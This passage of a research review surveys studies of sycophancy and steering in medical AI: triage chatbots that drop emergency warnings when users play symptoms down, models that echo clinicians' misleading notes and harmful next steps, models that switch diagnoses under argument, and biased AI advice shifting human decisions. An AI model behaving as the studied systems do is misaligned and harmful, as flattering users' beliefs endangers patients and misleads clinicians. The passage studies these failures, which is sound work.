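Another model, Qwen3-32B, graded the answers. It graded any answer that supported the user's belief as unsafe, even if the answer included warnings. Human annotators largely agreed with its grades in a sample of 100 conversations, but all 100 conversations came from a single model.

Health services already use chatbots with the same weakness. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three WhatsApp chatbots, one each for lung screening in India, children's hearing support in South Africa and diabetes coaching in Kenya. The chatbots ran on ChatGPT, Claude or MedGemma. Simulated users, modelled on the services' real users, wrote to them in local languages and styles. Some of these simulated users were bystanders, such as parents and teachers asking about a child.

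The chatbots recognised emergencies at first, then withdrew their warnings when users played the symptoms down. In one conversation, a woman 18 weeks pregnant reported vaginal bleeding. After she suggested that sex had caused it and said it had stopped, the chatbot told her that light spotting was usually not a problem. In another, a parent described signs of possible meningitis in a child with an ear infection, then said the child seemed less bothered by light. The chatbot called this a good sign that the infection might be clearing up. The Kenyan chatbot kept to its warning in only two of nine scenarios in which the user played symptoms down before its developers made changes, and in all nine afterwards.

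Mittal and colleagues describe these users as adding no new clinical information, but a report that bleeding has stopped is arguably information. The chatbot was wrong to treat that report as enough to make waiting safe. The researchers also traced some failures to the software around the model. In one conversation, the chatbot raised a concern about high blood pressure after a birth, but the software ended the session when the user sent a polite reply. A transcript alone would not have shown whether the model or the software was at fault.

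### A friend who thinks it is nothing serious

A bystander can also influence a model without writing to it, if the patient repeats what the bystander said. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, examined this in the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in one version with only symptoms and history and another with findings such as blood tests. For each of these 60 vignettes they made 16 variants by combining four changes:

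- whether the patient quoted a misleading comment, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious"
- whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as a lack of insurance
- whether the patient was Black or White
- whether the patient was a man or a woman

This produced 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct answers in advance. They accepted only one level for half of the vignettes and two neighbouring levels for the other half, which were borderline.

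The misleading comment mattered in the borderline cases. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gives the figures for these and for the clear cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours or sooner:

| Cases | Outcome | Without comment | With comment | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | Triage level changed | 3.3% (8 of 240) | 13.3% (32 of 240) | 11.7 (3.7 to 36.6) |
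| Clear and urgent | Under-triage | 17.9% (20 of 112) | 13.4% (15 of 112) | 0.31 (0.07 to 1.30) |

In the borderline cases, the recommendation changed four times as often when the patient quoted a comment. The odds ratio is much larger than four, partly because it compares odds instead of percentages and partly because the statistical model accounts for some vignettes being more prone to change than others. In the clear urgent cases, under-triage was slightly less common with the comment, but the difference was not significant. In the *Peer Review File* for the article, Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that a comment can influence the answer more when two levels are defensible than when the clinical signs are strong.

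The article's abstract describes friends and family who play symptoms down, but some of the comments in the test were false alarms. Of the 40 changes in borderline cases, counting those with and without a comment, 21 were towards less urgent care. These totals combine reassurance with alarm, so they do not show how often reassurance alone lowered the urgency. Of the 32 changes that occurred with a comment, 30 stayed within the range that the physicians accepted, so misleading comments rarely made the recommendations unsafe.

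The man with chest pressure might still be at risk. His account is less clear without the ache in his arm, and his wife's opinion could count for more. ChatGPT Health already tended to recommend waiting in such cases. When the physicians considered either the emergency department or a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours acceptable, it chose the less urgent option 72.7% of the time.

### The 52% figure and the format of the answer

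The study is best known for a different result, that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 responses). All 64 responses were to variants of four vignettes, which covered only two conditions, each with and without test results. The conditions were a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an additional test of stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses.

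Misleading comments cannot explain most of the asthma errors. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 28 of the 32 asthma responses, and 16 of the 32 involved no comment, so at least 12 errors occurred without one. Its explanations suggest another cause. In one, it noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of failing breathing, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. A reviewer of the article also pointed out that the 960 responses are a weaker test than their number suggests, because most of the variations had little effect on the answers.

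OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, according to Pulse, a British publication for general practitioners. The prompt was unusual in that it required the model to use only the information in the message and to choose a single letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much such instructions matter. They first gave five models 17 new scenarios, either with the exam-style instructions or as ordinary patient messages. Accuracy was 63.6% with the instructions and 70.1% without them. They then took a new asthma case and changed only the form of the answer, asking each model 25 times for a letter and 25 times for free text. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of its letter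 answers and all of its free-text answers. GPT-5.2 gave 4 correct answers with letters and 25 with free text, and Gemini 3 Flash gave 6 and 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

The second study did not support the earlier suggestion that natural conversation would remove much of the problem. The researchers gave six models the 60 original vignettes, without the misleading comments, in four formats. A physician checked that the versions in a patient's own words kept the same facts and urgency.

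| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with all the original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's own words | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Free-text answers scored slightly worse overall and much worse on the emergencies, partly because of how they were graded. Two language models converted each answer into one of the four levels, using only its main recommendation. For possible ketoacidosis, a typical answer was to check blood sugar and ketones, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the results were high or the patient could not test. The graders often scored this as seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which counted as under-triage. They never scored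 an answer to an emergency case as less urgent than that. About 60% of all free-text answers made more urgent care depend on something the patient still had to check or report.

A single-letter answer leaves out these conditions, but the conditions can be risky in real use. "Go to hospital if it gets worse" leaves the decision to the patient, and a patient who is sure he has reflux may explain away the worsening symptoms that should send him there. The researchers think the most important missing experiment is a test in which models can ask questions and receive scripted answers.

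The correct answer for the asthma case is also somewhat uncertain. The physician who checked a sample of the models' answers did not think the emergency department was the only defensible choice for a patient who could speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler. This case, described by symptoms alone, led to errors in every format.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues show that 52% is a poor estimate of how often current models miss emergencies. They did not test ChatGPT Health, and they cannot fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how it was scored. Their second study used only vignettes without misleading comments, so it did not measure the effect of those comments. In a small part of the first study, they ran all 16 variants of each symptom-only emergency case on two models. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 7 of 16 asthma variants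 and 9 of 16 ketoacidosis variants, and its answers varied particularly when the patient quoted a misleading comment.

### Psychiatric emergencies and confident mistakes

Judging the urgency of a psychiatric emergency depends even more on what the user chooses to tell the model, because a blood test or heart tracing seldom settles the question. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do when the user includes all the relevant facts. They wrote 112 vignettes at four levels of urgency and turned each into a single message, typically more than 500 words long. About a quarter of the messages were written as if from someone else, such as a relative, because a severely confused person is unlikely to ask a chatbot for help.

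The 15 chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%), each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. They often identified that the person was deteriorating badly but gave too much weight to the absence of a familiar warning sign, such as suicidal intent or violence. The other 763 of the 786 wrong answers recommended more urgent care than the case required.

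The result is not directly comparable with the 52% for ChatGPT Health because the cases, products and instructions differed. It does show that recent models can recognise most psychiatric emergencies from a complete account. A real user may write only two lines, or describe a relative's paranoia as stress. The study did not test such messages or give the user a mistaken belief.

Reassuring facts that have little to do with the danger can also change a chatbot's response. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health a case of a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A crisis hotline banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none when it also included normal test results, which don't measure suicide risk. Other suicide vignettes did not follow this pattern, and most never triggered the banner.

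The chatbots' stated confidence did not help identify their mistakes. In the psychiatric test, 95.6% of the available confidence ratings were "high", including the ratings for all 23 missed emergencies. ChatGPT Health gave its confidence as a percentage, which averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones. After the researchers adjusted for differences between vignettes, confidence no longer predicted whether an answer was right. When a chatbot repeats a user's belief with high confidence, the user learns little about whether the belief is true.

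## How a clinician's reasoning changes the model's advice

Many clinicians form their own opinion before they consult a model. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee general practitioners in Germany typically described working out their own diagnoses first and then using a model to verify or challenge them. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." The trainee was talking about the model's influence on the doctor, but a doctor who types a suspected diagnosis into the prompt also influences the model's advice.

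### An echo that looks like a second opinion

A second opinion is useful because the second doctor could have reached a different conclusion. Suppose a doctor's note on the man with chest pressure already suggests reflux, and the model's analysis lists reflux first. If the model would have produced the same list from the symptoms alone, its agreement is evidence for reflux. But if it repeated the diagnosis from the note, the doctor is reading their own opinion in different words, and the answer looks the same in both cases.

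This makes content steering harder to notice than open sycophancy. A model that answers "you're right, it's reflux" is visibly responding to the doctor, while a steered model may list the doctor's ideas under a heading such as "independent analysis" without saying where they came from. The doctor could detect the steering by asking about the case again without the note, but few busy doctors would.

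In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues found by accident that a clinician's reasoning can change a model's advice. In the trial, 70 US physicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the model's analysis first. The other group wrote down their own diagnoses and next steps, then pasted them into the model with the case. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case itself "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input".

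The person running the sessions noticed that the model did not seem to follow this instruction. The researchers therefore compared its analyses of two of the cases with physicians' notes on the same cases, using 29 analyses for which the model had received the notes and 29 for which it had not. If the model had followed the instruction, both groups would have matched the notes about equally often. All three of a physician's diagnoses appeared in 48% of the analyses when the model had received the notes, and in 3% when it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample is small and the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, but chance is unlikely to explain 14 complete matches against 1.

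Almost all the physicians said the model's recommendations had made them more confident in their own list of diagnoses. Some of those who had pasted in their notes may have gained confidence because the model repeated their own ideas. That cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the share reporting more confidence was about the same in the group that saw the model's analysis first (96%) and the other group (97%).

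### Sixty-one difficult cases

Several of the same researchers, at Stanford University and Microsoft, went on to measure content steering in a much larger experiment. They used 61 Case Records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which are detailed accounts of real and often puzzling patients, and removed the clinicians' discussion from each. They tested eight models, some of them with several amounts of inference-time reasoning, which made 21 configurations in all. Each configuration analysed every case 20 times under each of three conditions:

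- **Alone:** the model received only the case.
- **Expert notes:** it also received diagnoses and next steps from the journal's own discussion, including the correct diagnosis.
- **Misleading notes:** it received the same list without the correct diagnosis, and next steps that an inexperienced clinician might suggest.

In one case the patient had pernicious anaemia, in which the body fails to absorb vitamin B12. The expert notes listed this among six possible diagnoses and suggested measuring vitamin B12. The misleading notes omitted pernicious anaemia and suggested high-dose steroids, broad-spectrum antibiotics, a full-body CT scan and discharge with iron tablets. As in the trial, the model was instructed to do its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician.

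Without any notes, the models' answers shared three or more diagnoses with the expert clinicians in 65.8% of runs. With the expert notes, they did so in 93.5%. The share of runs with three or more next steps in common rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. Some overlap is expected even without notes, because two competent analyses of one patient will share conclusions, so a doctor who finds three of their own diagnoses in the answer cannot tell whether the model copied them.

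### What the model gains and loses from the notes

The expert notes made every configuration more likely to include the correct diagnosis in its list, by 20.4 percentage points on average. The misleading notes lowered that likelihood by 5.4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. The effects varied widely between models.

| Model | Correct diagnosis listed, alone | With expert notes | With misleading notes |
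|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 91.7% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.5% | 87.4% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 75.5% | 95.8% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 82.5% | 96.8% | 80.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no extended reasoning | 70.5% | 89.8% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 78.9% | 88.1% | 79.1% |

The improvement with expert notes is hard to interpret because the notes contained the answer. A program that copied the clinician's list without reading the case would score 100% with the expert notes and 0% with the misleading ones. GPT-4o moved a long way towards that pattern, losing 29.8 points with the misleading notes. Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, gained about 9 points from the expert notes and lost almost nothing from the misleading ones at either reasoning setting.

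Some of the improvement may arise because recognising a correct diagnosis is easier than thinking of it. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, gave seven models 1,035 cases with and without a list of possible answers. The models averaged 76.9% correct when they chose from the list and 57.0% when they had to name the diagnosis themselves, although lucky guesses account for part of the gap. A clinician's list of possible diagnoses could help a model in the same way.

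The misleading notes only left out the correct diagnosis, without arguing for a wrong one, so the losses show that a model can miss a diagnosis because the clinician did. The instructions called for three to seven diagnoses, and the ones the model took from the clinician may have left no room for the correct one.

Sharing notes makes the model's advice worse for the clinicians who most need help, those who have missed the correct diagnosis. Clinicians who have already listed it need the model less, so the averages don't show that sharing notes does more good than harm.

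The misleading notes hurt GPT-5's performance less when it reasoned more. Its loss shrank from 10.4 points without reasoning to 5.5, 4.3, 2.8 and then 1.7 points as the researchers raised its reasoning setting. The pattern was less consistent in other models. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, lost 3.1 points with no extended reasoning and 5.2 with the smallest amount.

Some models may look more robust than they are because they saw the published cases during training and could keep to a remembered diagnosis whatever the clinician wrote. The researchers found no consistent advantage for older cases across models, but their figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest one. On 31 cases published before its training data ended, the misleading notes did not lower its score (74.8% without them, 75.8% with them). On 30 newer cases, the notes lowered its score from 66.0% to 58.5%. Its three extended-reasoning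 settings showed the same difference. The cases in both groups were also unusually hard, and misleading notes might steer a model less on a routine patient whose diagnosis is obvious.

A medical student drafted the misleading notes and a clinician checked them, so they may not resemble the mistakes that doctors make. To test this, the researchers gave GPT-4o 25 unedited sets of notes from the earlier trial, in which physicians had missed both the correct diagnosis and the steps needed to find it. In three of the five cases, the model listed the correct diagnosis every time, with or without the notes. In the fourth, its score fell from 100% without the notes to 77.5% with them. In the fifth, which nine physicians had got wrong, it fell from 90.0% to 2.2%. The fifth case shows that the model can diagnose a case that misleads many doctors, yet almost always miss the diagnosis after reading their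 notes.

### Repeating dangerous advice

The notes also recommended next steps, and some of the misleading recommendations could have injured or killed the patient. Clinicians rated these 259 misleading steps on a World Health Organization scale of harm and judged 246 of them potentially harmful. The table gives the average share of these steps that a configuration repeated in its own plan.

| Potential harm | Repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Repeated in more than half of the runs |
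|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The models repeated the most dangerous steps least often, but they still repeated about a third of the potentially fatal ones at least once. Llama 3.3 70B repeated 33.3% of the potentially fatal steps in more than half of its runs, GPT-4o repeated 29.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning repeated 3.7%. These percentages imply that there were only 27 such steps, of which the models repeated nine, eight and one, respectively. Occasional repeats matter too, because a doctor usually asks only once. GPT-5 without reasoning repeated 11 of the 27 at least once.

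The method raises these figures in two ways. It counts some steps, such as an unnecessary scan, that a model might have suggested without the notes. And when two clinicians disagreed about how harmful a step was, the researchers kept the more severe rating.

The models that copied the most bad advice also copied the most good advice. GPT-4o repeated 95.8% of the experts' helpful steps in more than half of its runs, and Llama 3.3 70B repeated 93.5%. The Gemini models were the least likely to repeat harmful steps, but they consistently repeated only 51.4% to 55.1% of the helpful ones. This pattern is consistent with models differing mainly in how much they take from the clinician, and much less in how well they separate good suggestions from bad.

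A repeated recommendation harms a patient only if someone acts on it. No clinician read these answers, so the experiment cannot show how often doctors would spot a dangerous step or recognise it as their own. The researchers also tested several remedies, including a note to the model that the clinician was unsure.

### When the clinician argues

Steering happens without open disagreement, but the researchers also tested what happens when the clinician and the model disagree. They continued conversations in which the model's list included the correct diagnosis, and asked the model to choose the most likely diagnosis. A scripted clinician then argued for the correct diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, or for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly. In the anaemia case, the wrong diagnosis was cold agglutinin disease, in which antibodies destroy red blood cells, and the clinician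 supported it with five reasons drawn from the patient's results.

| Model | Switched after a correct argument | Switched after a wrong argument | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-80B, no reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 1.8 |

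GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B changed their advice to match nearly every argument, right or wrong, while Qwen3-80B with reasoning kept its advice despite nearly every argument, including those that would have corrected it.

The ratio in the last column divides the first rate by the second, and it measures how strongly a model's switch to the clinician's diagnosis suggests that the diagnosis is right. Suppose the clinician and the model disagree and are equally likely to be right. If GPT-4o then switches to the clinician's diagnosis, the probability that the clinician is right rises from 50% to only 51%. If GPT-5 with high reasoning switches, it rises to 81%. The calculation assumes that the rates in the experiment apply to the case at hand, but it shows why agreement from a compliant model is almost no evidence that the clinician is right. The clinician sees only that the model has switched, and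 may feel equally reassured by either model.

In the two GPT-5 rows, the model kept a correct diagnosis 93.8% of the time with high reasoning and 54.3% without reasoning, but high reasoning also made it much less likely to accept a correction. Which setting is better depends on how often the clinician is right. If the clinician is right in 20 of 100 disagreements, GPT-5 would end up with the correct diagnosis in about 80 with high reasoning and 61 without. If the clinician is right in 50, the figures are 60 and 70. The two settings do equally well when the clinician is right in about 40. High reasoning could therefore help when a trainee suggests a wrong diagnosis but make the model reject a specialist's correct one.

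It is not clear why reasoning has this effect. A model that has worked through the case at length may give less weight to later information, whatever its quality. The amount of reasoning seems to matter little, since GPT-5 accepted between 26.3% and 27.5% of corrections across its reasoning settings. The setting without reasoning used a separate version of GPT-5 made for chat, so some of the gap between it and the reasoning settings may come from other differences between the versions.

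A model should be less likely to adopt a poor diagnosis than a plausible wrong one, and this was true in 20 of the 21 configurations. Even so, when the suggested diagnosis was one that an experienced clinician would not have considered, GPT-4o switched to it 78.5% of the time.

Giving reasons had opposite effects on different models. GPT-5 without reasoning adopted the plausible wrong diagnosis in 45.7% of conversations when the clinician gave reasons and in 16.5% when the clinician only asserted it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 42.9% with reasons and 73.9% without. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the Claude model may examine stated reasons critically but treat a clinician's bare assertion as authoritative. The clinicians in the study argued briefly and clearly, which doctors on a busy ward may not do.

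### The weight of a medical title

Fang and colleagues tested the effect of authority. They first had each model reach a diagnosis from a complete case. The user then reported a wrong diagnosis from either experienced clinicians or neighbours with no medical training. In all seven models, final accuracy was 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points lower after the clinicians' opinion than after the neighbours'.

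GPT-5-mini dropped a correct diagnosis in 159 of the 1,035 cases after receiving the clinicians' message, but in only 20 after receiving the neighbours' message. In 43 of the 159, it did not name any disease. In the other 116, it named a wrong one, nearly always the one the clinicians had suggested. The two messages differed in more than their source, so the researchers ran a further test on GPT-5-mini in which they changed only the source. Its accuracy was 64.9% when the message came from clinicians and 71.8% when it came from neighbours.

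This comparison shows that a clinician's mistake is more dangerous than a layperson's. It doesn't show that models trust clinicians too much, because the clinicians in it were always wrong. In general, clinicians are right more often than neighbours, so it is sensible to trust them more.

On the largest set of cases, which came from medical exams, the gap between the two sources was larger for the four models with extra medical training (20.2 to 37.7 points) than for the three general ones (4.5 to 14.5 points). The researchers did not compare the same model before and after medical training, so the training may not be the cause. The result still matters to a hospital that chooses a medical model hoping for more independent advice.

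The number of clinicians who supported the correct diagnosis also mattered. When the user described a panel of five, GPT-5-mini was right in 62.4% of cases if one member supported it and in 90.0% if four did. Five independent opinions would be good evidence, but four doctors on a ward may agree because they all read the same admission note. If the model is told only that "the team thinks it's reflux", it has no information about whether the opinions are independent.

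A specialist's wrong diagnosis can also make recent general models less accurate. Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, tested five of them, including ChatGPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 200 dental and jaw cases in Turkish, with the optional reasoning modes switched off. The models got 53.5% to 65.0% of cases right when the question was neutral, but only 28.5% to 44.0% when the prompt said that a specialist radiologist had given a particular wrong diagnosis. Attributing the diagnosis to a specialist almost tripled the odds of a sycophantic answer, compared with suggesting the same diagnosis without naming a source (odds ratio 2.92, 95% confidence interval 2.52 to 3.37).

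After the models received the radiologist's supposed opinion, their stated confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers so, as in the triage tests, it did not indicate which answers were correct.

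## How biased or wrong advice changes people's decisions

Researchers can test how readily people act on bad advice by deciding in advance when the advice will be biased or wrong, and then comparing participants' decisions. Because participants cannot influence the advice, these experiments isolate the model's effect on the user, which is one half of the feedback loop. Only some of these experiments used a language model. Others used image-analysis software or an imaginary AI whose answers the researchers wrote.

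### Police or medical help

The crisis hotline experiment used a real language model. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) recruited 438 clinicians from hospitals in the US and Canada and 516 non-experts, mostly through social media and university email lists. Each participant read eight call summaries and, for each one, chose between sending medical help to the man described and calling the police. The instructions said to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers assigned the man's race and religion at random, so the same story described a Caucasian man to some participants and an African-American man to others, and some versions said he was Muslim.

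A group of 102 clinicians and 108 non-experts decided without advice. The others saw advice from GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers had fine-tuned one version on just 2,000 short sentences, which made it much more likely to suggest calling the police for African-American or Muslim men. An unbiased version suggested calling the police equally often for all groups. Some participants received the advice as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help"). Others saw a flag for risk of violence, or no flag if the model considered the risk low. Participants did not know which version the advice came from or, according to MIT EECS, that it could be biased.

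The table shows odds ratios for calling the police, with 95% confidence intervals. A ratio of 1 means the man's race or religion made no difference.

| Participants | Comparison | No advice | Biased instructions | Biased flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | African-American or Caucasian | 0.84 (0.60 to 1.17) | 1.54 (1.06 to 2.25) | 1.12 (0.76 to 1.65) |
| Clinicians | Muslim or religion not mentioned | 0.85 (0.60 to 1.20) | 1.49 (1.01 to 2.21) | 0.79 (0.53 to 1.18) |
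| Non-experts | African-American or Caucasian | 1.10 (0.81 to 1.50) | 1.55 (1.13 to 2.11) | 1.02 (0.73 to 1.42) |
| Non-experts | Muslim or religion not mentioned | 0.73 (0.53 to 1.01) | 1.72 (1.24 to 2.38) | 0.83 (0.58 to 1.17) |

Biased instructions produced biased decisions in both groups, and clinical training did not clearly protect against this. For example, an odds ratio of 1.54 means that if clinicians would call the police for 30% of Caucasian men, they would call the police for about 40% of African-American men in the same situation.

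### Why flags transmitted less bias

Hammaad Adam, who led the study, told MIT EECS that an instruction leaves little room for doubt, whereas a flag leaves people free to interpret the situation themselves. Participants also seem to have mostly ignored the flags, which would have kept the flags from passing on the model's bias. An instruction to call the police nearly tripled the odds that a clinician would do so, whether the model was biased (odds ratio 2.82) or not (2.74). A flag from the biased model had no detectable effect on clinicians (0.87) or non-experts (0.99).

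Clinicians did respond to flags from the unbiased model (1.57, 95% confidence interval 1.04 to 2.38). Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model recommended the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. If so, clinicians reacted to the number of flags and may not have noticed the racial and religious pattern in them. A model with the same bias but fewer flags might then have influenced them more.

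The advantage of flags over instructions is also less certain for race than for religion. The researchers tested each group separately and did not test the difference between the two formats. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that chance is unlikely to explain the difference for religion but could explain it for race.

Softer wording has a drawback when the advice is right. The man with chest pressure is probably more likely to call an ambulance if a chatbot tells him to than if it only mentions a risk of heart disease.

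### Bias without a biased user

In the hotline experiment, participants who received no advice showed no bias against African-American or Muslim men, but those who received biased instructions made biased decisions. The model therefore introduced the bias rather than confirming one that participants already had. This differs from the vicious circle that Passerini and colleagues describe, in which the user starts with a hypothesis and the model supports it.

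The finding does not rule out that a prejudiced user would follow biased advice even more readily. Testing this would require measuring participants' prejudice beforehand. The finding also does not prove that these participants were unbiased. The summaries stated race and religion outright, in phrases such as "as he is a practicing Muslim", and Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a name, an accent or a photograph might have provoked more prejudice. The intervals are also consistent with some bias, since the one for non-experts and race extends to 1.5.

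### Wrong suggestions on medical images

Radiologists can be very susceptible to wrong advice about images they are trained to read. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A simulated AI system, presented as real, suggested a category for each one. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

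| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow the AI when it wrongly suggested a more suspicious category, an error that can lead to needless biopsies.

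The study does not show how far the wrong suggestions reduced accuracy because, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not compare these results with those of radiologists working without AI. If the correct suggestions helped, accuracy without any advice would have been below 80%, and the harm from wrong suggestions would have been smaller than the table implies. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, adds that a system that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases is far worse than those in clinical use. Radiologists who work with a better system encounter fewer errors, but they may check less carefully because errors are rare.

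Other studies do compare people's decisions with and without AI advice. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same cases without AI. The missing mark was enough to lower detection, even though nobody had told the readers that these breasts were healthy. Similarly, a chatbot that discusses only antacids may leave a man thinking less about his heart. However, the sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately chosen many cases that the AI got wrong.

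False alarms from software can also mislead people who read medical scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without software that marks possible aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. For scans on which the software raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave the lowest rating of suspicion in 19 of 30 readings without it and in 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. By this measure, the false alarms did not affect the very experienced readers, unlike the radiologists in the mammography study. One possible reason is that a mark on a scan shows an expert which spot to check, while a suggested category does not.

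People may defer to machines no more than to other advisers. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, physicians received the same incorrect advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to rely on advice when unsure.

### Anchoring under time pressure

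People often follow advice to a degree rather than completely or not at all. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured this with 28 pathology experts, who estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. The experts judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same images with predictions from image-analysis software. The predictions were the software's actual output, and about half of them were substantially wrong. In each round, the experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

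A common measure of influence in such experiments is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. For example, an expert first estimates 20% tumour cells, the software predicts 40%, and the expert settles on 30%. The expert has moved 10 of the 20 percentage points towards the software's prediction, so the weight is 0.5. Even this partial shift raises the estimate above 25%, the minimum that one DNA sequencing method requires. If the first estimate was right, the laboratory may use that method on a sample with too few tumour cells and miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

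The experts gave the software an average weight of about 0.5, on a version of this measure that always lies between 0 and 1. This can be reasonable, because averaging two independent estimates of similar quality can reduce error. The software brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average, but the experts also moved towards its poor predictions, though by less than towards its better ones.

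In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, an expert who had been on the correct side of the 25% line moved to the wrong side after the software's estimate fell there. In 29 others, the software led an expert from the wrong side to the correct one. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including the many in which the software was right, so it looks more reassuring beside the mammography results than it should. The rate must be higher among assessments in which only the software was wrong. However, no expert made a second estimate without the software, so some of the 38 changes may be ordinary inconsistency on images close to the line.

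People relied more on the advice under time pressure, giving it an average weight of 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it. Harmful changes were equally frequent in both conditions (19 each), but the resulting estimates were further from the truth with the countdown (27.8 percentage points on average, compared with 19.4 without it). With so few cases, this difference in severity is only suggestive. Research outside medicine is divided, and Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied less on automation when time was short. A ten-second countdown also differs from the pressure in an emergency department, where staff are short of time because patients keep arriving.

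More experienced experts relied on the software less. The weight they gave its advice fell by about 0.06 with each step on a four-step scale from under 5 to over 15 years of practice. Experts who were sure of their unaided estimates also relied on it slightly less, but those who felt sure while using it relied on it more. This may be because agreement with the software made them feel sure. If so, a clinician's confidence after consulting an AI does not show that they checked its answer.

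### Errors planted in a language model's advice

A wrong suggestion from a language model comes with fluent reasons, which could make it harder to reject than a number or a mark on a scan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional sources whenever they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

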